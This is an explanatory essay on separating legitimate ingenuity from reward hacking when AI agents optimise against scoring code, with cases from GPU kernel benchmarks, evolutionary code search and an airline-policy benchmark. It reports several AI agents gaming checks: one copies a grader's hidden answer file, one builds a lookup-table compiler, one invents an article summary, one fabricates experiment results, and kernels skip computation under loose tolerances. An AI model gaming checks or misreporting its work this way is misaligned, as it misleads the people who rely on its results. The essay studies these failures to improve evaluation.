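# Telling legitimate ingenuity from exploitation when AI agents beat their scoring code

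## How scoring code ranks an agent's work, and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model with tools: it can write a program, run it, read the output and try again. Researchers and companies set such agents to work on problems where a computer can check the result, such as making a program run faster or finding a mathematical object with some extreme property. People seldom read everything the agent produces. A second program, the scoring code, runs whatever the agent hands in and turns it into a number, and the number settles which attempt counts as the best. (Papers also call this program a grader, an evaluator, a verifier or a harness.)

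Occasionally an agent's score is far higher than anyone expected. The agent may have found a method that the author of the scoring code never considered, or it may have found a flaw in that code. The score is a legitimate gain if the submission does the task, even if nobody foresaw the method, but the submission is an exploit if its score comes from the flaw. Some high scores are disputed gains, meaning that competent people read the submitted program and disagree about whether it did the task.

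### From task to score

*KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark that several later studies build on, shows the steps in a simple form. It tests whether language models can write GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one computation on a graphics processor. The model receives a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must submit a faster program with the same output. To check correctness, the scoring code runs both programs on the same five random inputs and compares the outputs. It then measures speed by timing both programs on the same graphics card and dividing the reference program's time by the new program's time.

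speed-up = time of the reference program / time of the submission

If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the submission takes 1, the score is 2. Whoever runs the agent keeps the highest-scoring attempt and often gives it back to the agent as the starting point for the next round.

Commercial systems follow the same order with more checks. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes three stages. The first checks whether the code parses and is safe to run, and code that fails gets a penalty as large as minus a trillion. The second runs functional tests in an isolated environment. The third measures what the customer cares about, such as speed or memory use. The harness then returns one number to the search system, and no person may take part in the scoring. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, the system cannot search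 a problem if a human must judge the quality of solutions by hand.

The correctness check can give partial credit or act as a hard gate. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four tests out of five scores 0.8, because a bare pass or fail gives the search no direction. The page on optimization targets instead recommends a hard gate, which gives a wrong program a failing score however fast it is, and presents that gate as the main defence against gaming. Both recommendations make sense, but partial credit lets a wrong program become the parent of the next round, and a hard gate discards programs that are nearly right.

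### Evolutionary code search

In evolutionary code search, a language model rewrites programs, scoring code ranks them, and the highest-ranked become the starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve, established the method.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points in an *n*-dimensional grid, where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges. The problem is to find the size of the largest cap set, which mathematicians know exactly only up to six dimensions. The researchers wrote the outer program, which starts from an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The language model wrote only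 the function that assigns priorities, which began as a constant. FunSearch ran each new version, discarded those that crashed, exceeded their limits or gave invalid output, and stored the rest with their scores. Each new prompt showed the model two stored programs in order of score, chosen with a preference for high scorers. After on the order of a million samples from the model, the search produced a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. This setup left little room for an exploit, because the outer program never adds a point that breaks the rule and the score is the number of points in the set.

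*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that works on a larger scale than FunSearch, which evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve edits whole files in any language, and its scoring code may run for hours. The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts AlphaEvolve may change, and a function called "evaluate" that returns the scores. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. It asks the model for an edit, applies it, runs "evaluate" and stores the new program with its score. Users can put quick tests first, so that only promising programs reach the slower ones. In much of the mathematical work, the evolved program is itself a search procedure. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025)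 gave each such procedure a fixed amount of time and scored it by the best object it found.

In July 2026, AlphaEvolve became available to any Google Cloud customer, as InfoQ reported in *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). Customers write and host the scoring code themselves, so they are responsible for its quality.

A scoring error matters more in an evolutionary search than in a one-off test, because the search prefers high-scoring programs as parents and so copies any exploit that scores well. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 logged runs of three search methods. One task asked for a program that schedules 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The top program scored five times the baseline but scheduled only 3 of the 300.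 In the worst run on that task, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as those programs.

### Why the scoring code is narrower than the task

A task is what a person wants done, and people rarely write all of it down. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking (2026)*, a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months uncovering constraints they had not stated at the start. Scoring code contains only the checks somebody thought of and had the resources to run.

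The first problem is that a finite set of tests cannot cover every case. KernelBench tests kernels on five random inputs, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that these leave out other memory layouts, array shapes and hardware. The paper shows a kernel that KernelBench graded as correct even though its parallel threads read one another's results without the necessary guard, and it concludes that the benchmark overestimates the share of correct kernels by 31%. In competitive programming, too, a program can improve on the tests available to the agent without improving on the tests that decide its final score. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) took programs that had improved on a contest's public tests and rescored them on its private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted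 on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while another lost 1,610, even though the second system's public score had gone up.

A kernel's speed also depends on the hardware it runs on. KernelBench ran its main evaluation on one model of graphics card, NVIDIA's L40S, and a kernel that suits that card's memory and processing units may lose its speed advantage on a different card.

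A speed-up is the baseline program's running time divided by the new program's, so it depends as much on the baseline as on the agent's code. Earlier evaluations used PyTorch at its standard 32-bit precision as the baseline. A single global setting switches recent NVIDIA cards to a less precise format, TF32, which can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) points out that a kernel that turns on TF32 internally will seem much faster than that baseline, when it only matches the speed practitioners routinely get.

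The scoring code also sets a tolerance, the largest numerical difference from the reference answer that still counts as correct. Some difference is unavoidable because computers round, and doing operations in a different order changes the rounding. *AutoKernel* (2026) allows an error of 0.01 in one 16-bit format and 0.0001 in 32-bit. A fixed tolerance can pass a wrong program when the right answers are small. If they are all around 0.001, a program that returns only zeros is within 0.01 of every one of them. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) prevents this by dividing the error by the size of the answer.

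More tests, machines and baselines would narrow the gap, but scoring would take longer. A search may run the scoring code thousands of times, and Google Cloud advises its customers to keep each run to about ten minutes.

### Accepting an exploit, rejecting a discovery

Scoring code can therefore be wrong by accepting an exploit, as it did with the schedule that left out 297 transactions, or by rejecting a discovery.

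Accepted exploits are easier to catch than rejected discoveries, because they sit at the top of the ranking, where people look, and a reader of the program can often see the trick. A rejected discovery lies among the failures. In a system like FunSearch, which discards every program that fails its checks, nobody will read it and no later program will build on it. Published counts of exploits are therefore a poor guide to how often scoring code is wrong overall.

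Precautions against exploits can also cause scoring code to reject more legitimate discoveries. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* offers two rules of thumb: a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded its answer, and a program should give identical output when run twice on the same input. Both rules will catch real exploits, but a program that replaces a long search with a formula may also finish in microseconds, and a legitimate search that draws fresh random numbers will fail the second test.

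People who audit a result afterwards can make the same mistake. In the kernel study that divided errors by the size of the answer, the researchers also re-timed the claimed speed-ups, at one point with a timing loop they had written themselves. The graphics card lowered its clock speed during the loop's pauses between trials, which led the researchers to retract a result that was real. They now advise against home-made timing loops.

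*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark, is a clear case where the answer key was at fault. The organisers collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. The organisers gave the agents specific values to put into their formulas, so that each answer was a number or short list of numbers that was hard to guess, and no language model had to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, ended with 49 of 50 correct.

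Astra's first score was lower because the organisers counted several more of its answers as errors when they disagreed with the key. The organisers and specialists then looked more closely and found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. The specialists corrected these, and Astra's answer matched the correction in every case. After the final runs, the organisers also found that two problem statements had not fully specified their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible. They widened the key to accept the conventions the agents had used.

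The people who wrote the answer key concluded that their own key was wrong, which makes the verdict more credible. They could check it because the problem was a physics calculation, so they could derive the answer again. When a key contains a mistake, any agent good enough to avoid that mistake loses marks, so this kind of error should become more frequent as agents become more capable than the people who write the keys. The organisers would probably have missed the error here if they had assumed that the agents were wrong whenever they disagreed with the key.

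### Earlier cases

This problem is older than language models. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes, and scoring code, called a "fitness function", determines which ones reproduce. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for the surprises they had been telling one another about for years, and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

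One case is a plain exploit. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, was repairing a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which got full marks because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

Adrian Thompson's circuit is harder to classify. Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly. Performance got worse when Thompson disabled some elements that had no connection to the main circuit, apparently because the circuit relied on a subtle electromagnetic coupling that a human designer would not have considered. The circuit also worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on the manufacturing quirks of that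 particular chip. Lehman and colleagues class it among the unexpected but valid solutions, and it did perform the task on the chip where it evolved, but anyone who needed a design for a thousand chips would have had to reject it.

The same collection contains a false alarm. For a signal-routing problem, Babak Hodjat's system produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The experimenters suspected that the solutions exploited a bug in the scoring, so they ran one on every possible input, a test that few tasks are small enough to allow. The solution was correct every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

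Two years later Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argued that ingenuity and gaming come from the same ability. In their example of gaming, a simulated robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block over instead. Their example of ingenuity is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, surprising experts. Both systems found an unforeseen way to a high score, but the cases differed in how well the score matched what people wanted. Krakovna and colleagues placed such solutions on a spectrum and wrote that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". They also noted that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so scoring code that worked well for one generation of agents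 can fail with the next.

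## Five proposed tests for calling a high score an exploit

Krakovna and colleagues saw no objective way to separate ingenuity from gaming, but people who run agents still have to decide, and researchers have used at least five tests. Two compare the score with another measurement, such as the real objective or performance on tests the agent could not see. The other three depend on what the designer intended, what the agent knew and what the rules said. Most of these researchers wanted to count or prevent exploits, so a test that works well across a thousand runs may help little in judging one disputed program.

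### The score rises while the real objective falls

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, the usual name in the research literature for exploiting a score. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent follows a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and collects rewards. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two reward functions are hackable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, such that

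J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The reward functions then rank the two policies in opposite order. If J₁ is the score and J₂ the real objective, an agent that switches from π to π′ raises its score but does worse work.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 despite being worth twice as much to the owner. Roughly, a score can leave things out as long as they are together worth no more than the least valuable thing it includes.

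Few scores meet this standard. If the agent may also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, the only scores that can never conflict with the real objective are those that rank every policy exactly as the objective does and those that are the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Unless the score's weights point the same way as the objective's, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. By contrast, a safe and useful score always exists for a finite set of policies, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) includes in its corrected version of the theorem. Programs up to a fixed length form a finite set, but knowing that a safe score exists is not enough to write one.

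The test works best where anyone can observe the real objective. Skalse and colleagues cite the case of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Its points went up but it stopped racing, so the problem was clear without a theory of intention.

The real objective is usually hard to measure, which is why people wrote a score. The definition also describes a pair of reward functions rather than a submission. Nearly all scoring code is hackable in this sense, including code on which an honest agent has just done well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) turns the idea into a check on a single run by looking for a step where the score rises and independently assessed performance falls. The paper notes that this check misses exploits that were present from the start or that leave the quality of the work unchanged.

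Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes an exploit that still produced the correct answer. An agent had to search a 50-megabyte service log and write down the identifiers of certain records, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found the grader's file of precomputed identifiers, and copied them in two calls. Thaman recorded the run as both a success and an exploit, which makes sense if the purpose is to test whether the agent can search logs, but less sense if someone only wants the identifiers.

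### The gain disappears on unseen tests

Held-out tests stand in for the objective that nobody can measure directly. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a study by Bingchen Zhao and three colleagues at the company Weco AI, gives the idea in numbers. An agent improves a program against a public score, and the researchers then compute a private score that the agent never saw. The study defines two quantities in words, which amount to these formulas:

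hacking rate = optimisations that improve the public score but not the private score / all optimisations

hacking gap = (public improvement / public baseline) − (private improvement / private baseline)

For GPU kernels, the public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a full model containing it. Suppose a new kernel runs 1.8 times as fast as the baseline on its own, but the full model trains at 0.95 times its former speed. This optimisation counts towards the hacking rate, and its hacking gap is 0.8 − (−0.05) = 0.85. Each change is divided by its baseline because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, a raw difference between a score and an objective changes with the units.

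The same group produced the best example of an exploit that held-out tests expose. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build whole systems, such as a C compiler, which translates any valid C program into machine instructions. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up its input in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search ranked programs by the visible tests, so the table ranked higher.

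That verdict is fair only if the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification. Zhao and colleagues' held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires, and a reference program passes both the visible and the held-out tests. Even so, a gap between the two scores does not always come from an exploit. One agent built a database that handled each type of query separately. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, which combined the types. Zhao and colleagues say that this agent was not hacking deliberately, but their measure still counts the failure. They also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without seeing their tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and the gap arose almost entirely because it accepted programs it should have rejected as invalid.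 Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, but "unfinished" seems a better word for a compiler that nobody had tested on invalid programs.

The kernel study has a similar problem. A kernel may be much faster than the baseline without speeding up training, if that kernel accounts for little of the training time. The hacking-rate formula groups such a legitimate but unimportant speed-up with fake ones.

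Held-out tests can also miss exploits. If the visible and held-out tests use the same faulty timer, a program that exploits the fault keeps its advantage on both. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems in which agents could hard-code answers or edit the test files, compared held-out tests with an LLM judge, a language model that reads each submission and classifies it as legitimate or not. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. This result is encouraging for routine screening, although people need the least help with unambiguous cases.

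### The designer did not intend it

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. This definition can work well, as in one of their settings where a model must complete a set of written tasks, each in its own file, but one file is empty. The instructions mention that the scoring code loosely checks that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring code, and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. It is clear without a held-out test that no user could have wanted that summary.

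This test is ambiguous because "unintended" can mean either unforeseen or unwanted. AlphaGo's Move 37 was unforeseen but welcome. To be useful, the test has to be whether the designer would accept the method after seeing it, but by then the designer knows the result and often has a reason to like or dislike it. Developers and users may also want different things. Some designers never considered the matter, so they can only form an intention after the fact.

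### The agent knew the act was unwanted

Psychologists study how people exploit loopholes by satisfying the words of a request but not its purpose. Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023) write in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* that people who do this understand what the other person meant. That understanding separates a loophole from a mistake, and it suggests a test for agents: a high score is an exploit if the agent knew that the designer would not want the method and used it anyway.

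*Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) opens with a mother who tells her daughter that she does not want to see anything on the floor, so the girl puts all her toys on the bed. The researchers surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that 60% of the children used loopholes or had in the past. On average, the behavior started between five and six, peaked at seven or eight, and faded around nine or ten. Some parents reported loopholes at age two, which the researchers attributed to honest misunderstanding.

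They then asked 55 adults to judge stories in which a child obeyed, refused or found a loophole. The adults expected the loophole to bring less trouble than refusal and to be funnier than either alternative. Bridgers and colleagues suggest that loopholes bring less trouble partly because the child can claim to have been confused. Some of the children they interviewed recognised this too. A nine-year-old thought that a boy who was told to stop playing on his Xbox and picked up a PlayStation deserved no trouble if he was confused and a little if he did it on purpose. Only 20 children took part in that experiment, but *Learning Loopholes*, with 733 participants across four studies, also found that children start using loopholes at five to six and expect them to bring less trouble than disobedience.

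Adults do the same when the stakes are higher. *Loopholes* (2025), a later paper on the same research, opens with an example from the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill-workers, and the Cossacks formed a line across the road but sat still while the marchers ducked under their horses. The study found that people use loopholes most often with equals and superiors, and that they expect others to use them when goals conflict and refusing openly would have bad consequences.

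Bridgers and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machines did not wilfully misunderstand goals "any more than a bridge is being lazy by falling down". Language models have complicated that comparison. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin told models to comply with the user but keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible. The user then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, yet when asked what the user wanted, it answered "more than one" every time.

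Another experiment used a card game with ambiguous scoring rules of the form "A and B or C". A player can group the conditions in two ways, which may change how many points a card earns. The researchers gave each rule twice, with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would average 50 out of 100. A higher average means that the model changed its reading to suit its interests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most among the commercial models, though its average was far below 100. A version with tax law was harder to interpret. Many models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less tax, and a model that believes this is not knowingly defying anyone when it picks the lower rate.

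The swapped payoffs reveal a motive without relying on the model's own explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues make a similar comparison by showing an email assistant a message that recommends replacing either the email assistant or an assistant for the chat program Slack. They check whether the model hides the message more often when it recommends replacing the email assistant. Such comparisons measure a tendency over many runs and cannot establish whether a particular submission was deliberate.

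For a single run, people have to rely on what the agent wrote while it worked. Choi and colleagues caution that this written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced the behaviour, and they take no position on whether the models have beliefs about intentions. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, but models often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. One model invented the results of a machine-learning experiment and submitted an empty model file, explaining that it was prioritising a valid submission because time was short.

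Choi's set-up also differs from an ordinary request because the instructions told the model to keep its rings. The model betrayed the user's trust by following that instruction. Agents told to maximise a score are in much the same position.

A more basic objection is that this test judges the agent, not the program. GenProg, the repair system whose sorting program always returned an empty list, did not understand what its users wanted, so under this test its program would not be an exploit, even though it did not sort. Someone can ignore the agent's state of mind when deciding whether to install a program, but probably not when deciding whether to trust the agent with the next job.

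### The rules forbade it

Rules can describe a forbidden act precisely enough that a reader can check the code for it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of exploit. In one, the submission calls the standard routine it was supposed to replace. In another, it calls that routine and then passes the result through a custom kernel that only copies it. In a third, the submission contains a new kernel but never runs it. Two people who read such a program will agree on whether it breaks the rule, whatever they think the designer intended.

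The list is based on tricks the researchers had already seen, so it will miss new ones. Broader rules can catch new tricks, but they also flag borderline cases. Thaman's benchmark automatically flagged runs that touched the grader's private files. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and judged 47 to be correctly flagged. The other three were borderline because the agent had listed a folder's contents without using them. The instructions did not mention exploits or monitoring, so the agents did not know about the rule. A hidden rule is adequate for counting exploits but a poor basis for accusing an agent of breaking a rule.

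Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit instructions against particular exploits substantially reduced gaming but did not end it. After such an instruction, anyone can recognise the remaining cases as violations. Submissions that the rules don't cover are the hardest to judge, and they are also the most likely to contain a new method. Allowing everything the rules don't cover would let exploits pass, but prohibiting it would reject so many discoveries that the search would lose much of its value.

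### A sorting program under all five tests

Suppose scoring code times a submission as it sorts lists of 1,000 integers, all between 0 and 255. A general sorting method compares pairs of numbers and needs about 1,000 × log₂ 1,000, or 10,000, comparisons. Counting sort makes no comparisons. It keeps 256 counters, one for each possible value, and goes through the list once to count how often each value occurs (1,000 steps). It then goes through the counters in order (256 steps) and writes out each value the right number of times. That is about 1,256 steps, not counting the writing. The method depends on the small range, because the program would have no counter for a number such as 300.

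The agent might have learned the range from the task text. Or the text might specify only "integers", and the agent might have found the range by reading the program that generates the test lists. Or the agent's program might recognise the timed lists and return stored answers without sorting anything.

| Test | Range in the task text | Range only in the test generator | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
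| True goal | Legitimate | Depends on which lists people will sort | Exploit |
| Held-out tests | Legitimate | Legitimate if the hidden lists have the same range, exploit if they go beyond it | Exploit, if the hidden lists are new |
| Designer's intention | Legitimate | Depends on why the designer chose 255 | Exploit |
| Agent's knowledge | Legitimate | Depends on whether the agent thought the range was part of the task | Exploit, if the agent understood the task |
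| Stated rules | Legitimate | Exploit, because the program fails on some integers | Exploit, because the text asked for sorting |

The submitted program is the same in the first two columns. If people will use it on arbitrary integers, the score and the users' real objective are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because the score ranks counting sort above an ordinary sort and the real objective ranks it below. If the users sort the brightness values of image pixels, which commonly range from 0 to 255, the agent has found what they needed and the task text was badly written. The designer may know which use is intended, or may have typed 255 out of habit with no particular use in mind.

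The middle case becomes harder to classify if the agent adds a check. The program first looks through the list, uses counting sort if every number is between 0 and 255, and otherwise uses an ordinary sort. It now satisfies the text, since it sorts any integers correctly. On the timed lists, the check adds 1,000 steps, for a total of 2,256, and the program is still about 4.4 times as fast as the general method by this count. On lists of numbers up to a million, the check almost always fails at the first number, so the program runs at practically the speed of the ordinary sort.

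If the hidden lists are of that kind, only the public score improves. The hacking-rate formula then counts this program as an exploit, with a hacking gap of about 3.4, even though it is never wrong and hardly ever slower. That seems wrong to me for anyone who sometimes sorts small numbers.

 

### An airline policy with a way around it

A dispute of this kind arose in November 2025 over τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark from Sierra. In it, an agent plays an airline employee who must follow a written policy. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it lets every passenger change cabin and allows flight changes in the higher cabins. When a distressed customer needed a later flight, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the cabin and then changing the flight. The benchmark's correct answer was a refusal, so the proposal was marked as a failure.

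Anthropic, which makes the model, described the episode in two ways. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the route "insightful (and legitimate)", but notes that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking. The model's system card, a longer technical report on Anthropic's own testing, is more reserved, describing the route as a way to reach an outcome the policy was meant to prevent and noting a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also describes another loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one on the grounds that this was not a "modification".

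The agent gained no points from this, so it was not exploiting the scoring code. If it exploited anything, it exploited the airline's policy on the customer's behalf. The stated rules permitted the upgrade, though the benchmark's designers evidently did not intend it. But they were writing for an imaginary airline, and a real one might have been happy to sell the more expensive ticket. In its reasoning, the agent described the route as legitimate and within the policy. This shows that it paid close attention to the policy's wording, but not whether it understood the policy's purpose.

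Anthropic submitted a corrected version of the airline tasks to the benchmark's creators. Opus 4.5 scored about 70% on the original and 87.8% on the corrected version, but the new version also fixed other errors in the tasks and their grading, so the loopholes account for only part of the difference. Anthropic advised against using the original airline section to compare models. When it reworded the policy to say that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, direct or indirect, the model stopped using the loopholes.

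## Lower numerical precision in GPU programs

A GPU kernel can run faster if it keeps fewer digits of each number. Engineers do this routinely, and scoring code rewards it as long as the output stays within the tolerance. Whether the kernel deserves the higher score depends on how precise the answer had to be, which task descriptions often don't specify.

### How FP32, TF32 and BF16 store a number

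Computers store fractions in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, several bits give the exponent (the rough size of the number) and the rest, called the mantissa, give its digits. PyTorch uses FP32 by default, which holds about seven decimal digits. TF32 and BF16 have as many exponent bits as FP32 but fewer mantissa bits, so they cover about the same range of sizes with fewer digits.

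In a format with *m* mantissa bits, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 2^−m apart, so rounding to the nearest one causes an error of at most half that gap.

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Total bits | Largest rounding error between 1 and 2 | Nearest number to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | 32 | 2^−24, about 0.00000006 | 1.10000002 |
| TF32 | 1 + 8 + 10 | 19 | 2^−11, about 0.0005 | 1.0996 |
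| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | 16 | 2^−8, about 0.004 | 1.1016 |

TF32 mode keeps numbers in memory as 32-bit values but reduces the work done in the Tensor Cores, units on NVIDIA cards that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), Tensor Cores in this mode read only the first 10 mantissa bits of each input, so multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should leave it unchanged, can slightly alter its values. BF16 also halves the memory per number, and Tensor Cores process it about twice as fast as TF32.

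*KernelBench-Verified*, the main study in this case, mistakenly describes TF32 as having a 19-bit mantissa. MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, part of the documentation of a medical-imaging library, correctly gives the format 19 bits in total, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. With a 19-bit mantissa, TF32 would be 512 times as precise as it is, and switching it on would lose much less precision. The name can cause confusion because it suggests 32 bits. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Bug? matmul seems to cast to float16 internally*, a user who had run into the loss of accuracy remarked that the format "should be tf19 really".

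### Why two correct programs disagree

Even in FP32, a correct kernel will rarely match the reference digit for digit. Just above 16,777,216 (2^24), FP32 can hold only even numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then adding another 1 leaves it unchanged. But if a program adds the two 1s first and then the large number, it gets 16,777,218.

A GPU kernel splits a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. Two correct kernels that split the sum differently will round differently. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results between releases, or between CPUs and GPUs. The reference program also has rounding errors, so a submission whose output differs from the reference may be more accurate.

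*KernelBench-Verified* estimates how large these honest differences get. When a program adds *N* numbers, the rounding errors go up and down and partly cancel, so the total error typically grows with the square root of *N*:

typical error ≈ ε × √N

Here ε is the largest rounding error of a single operation, which is 2^−24 for FP32, and √N is 1,000 for a million numbers. The paper makes a second mistake by giving 2^−24 as 1.19 × 10^−7, which is 2^−23, and so estimates the error at 1.2 × 10^−4. The correct value of 2^−24 is about 6.0 × 10^−8, which lowers the estimate to 6 × 10^−5.

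The difference matters somewhat for the paper's argument that a tolerance of 0.0001 is too strict for honest kernels and 0.001 is about right. With the correct value, a single sum of a million numbers should pass the stricter check. The paper also allows for several sums in a row and for functions such as the exponential, which brings its estimate to 6 × 10^−4. Halving that gives 3 × 10^−4, which is still between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the conclusion holds, but by a smaller margin.

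### The tolerance check

KernelBench and its successors compare outputs with a PyTorch function called allclose. A submission passes if every number in its output satisfies

|submission − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

where atol is an absolute allowance and rtol is an allowance in proportion to the answer. *KernelBench-Verified* sets both to the same value, 0.001 for FP32 and 0.01 for BF16. At 0.001, the check allows an error of 0.101 if the right answer is 100.

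The absolute tolerance matters most when the right answers are tiny, as in a softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. One KernelBench problem has rows of 393,216 numbers, so the correct fractions are around 0.0000025, four thousand times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* found two kernels that skipped the computation and still passed. An automatic cheating check missed both because it searched for forbidden library calls and these kernels made none. The model produced them in ordinary sampling, without any training or search to raise its score.

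People usually choose tolerances by hand. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that these are typically ten to a thousand times looser than the kernels' actual error. It proposes computing the reference in 64-bit precision and setting a separate tolerance for each operation and format. On 24 kernels that the researchers assembled to test it, this check, combined with more varied inputs, caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a kernel benchmark from NVIDIA, sets most of its tolerances by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the observed absolute error.

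### How METR treated precision in 2025

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, adapted KernelBench in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) to test agents built on models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. The correctness check allowed an absolute error of 0.01, so METR removed every task whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors would probably have decided what counted as correct. It listed the tolerance as a limitation of the study, noting that engineers also judge a kernel by how well the whole model performs and how stably it trains, or apply a tighter limit.

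METR had no rule against lower precision. It compared the agents' kernels with code produced by PyTorch's standard acceleration tools, which it also allowed to use lower precision. Some of these comparison programs converted the model to BF16 and converted the result back at the end, so an agent that did the same had no advantage over them. But the headline speed-up of 1.81 for o3-mini was measured against the original PyTorch code, so it includes any gain from lower precision.

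Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later repaired many of the tasks METR had flagged, so that their outputs stay within the range the tolerances are meant for. It left open whether a kernel may use lower precision than its reference.

### GPT-5.5 against a TF32 baseline

By 2026 that gap accounted for much of the apparent progress. In July, researchers at Meta and Stanford, including one who had helped create KernelBench, published *KernelBench-Verified*, which tested seven models on the 250 KernelBench problems. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, and only the fastest correct one counted. The paper averaged speedups using the geometric mean, so a kernel twice as fast as the baseline and another half as fast average to 1.

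If the usual FP32 baseline takes 8 milliseconds and a submission that only switches on TF32 takes 4, the submission scores 2. If the baseline also used TF32, it would take about 4 milliseconds too, and the same submission would score about 1.

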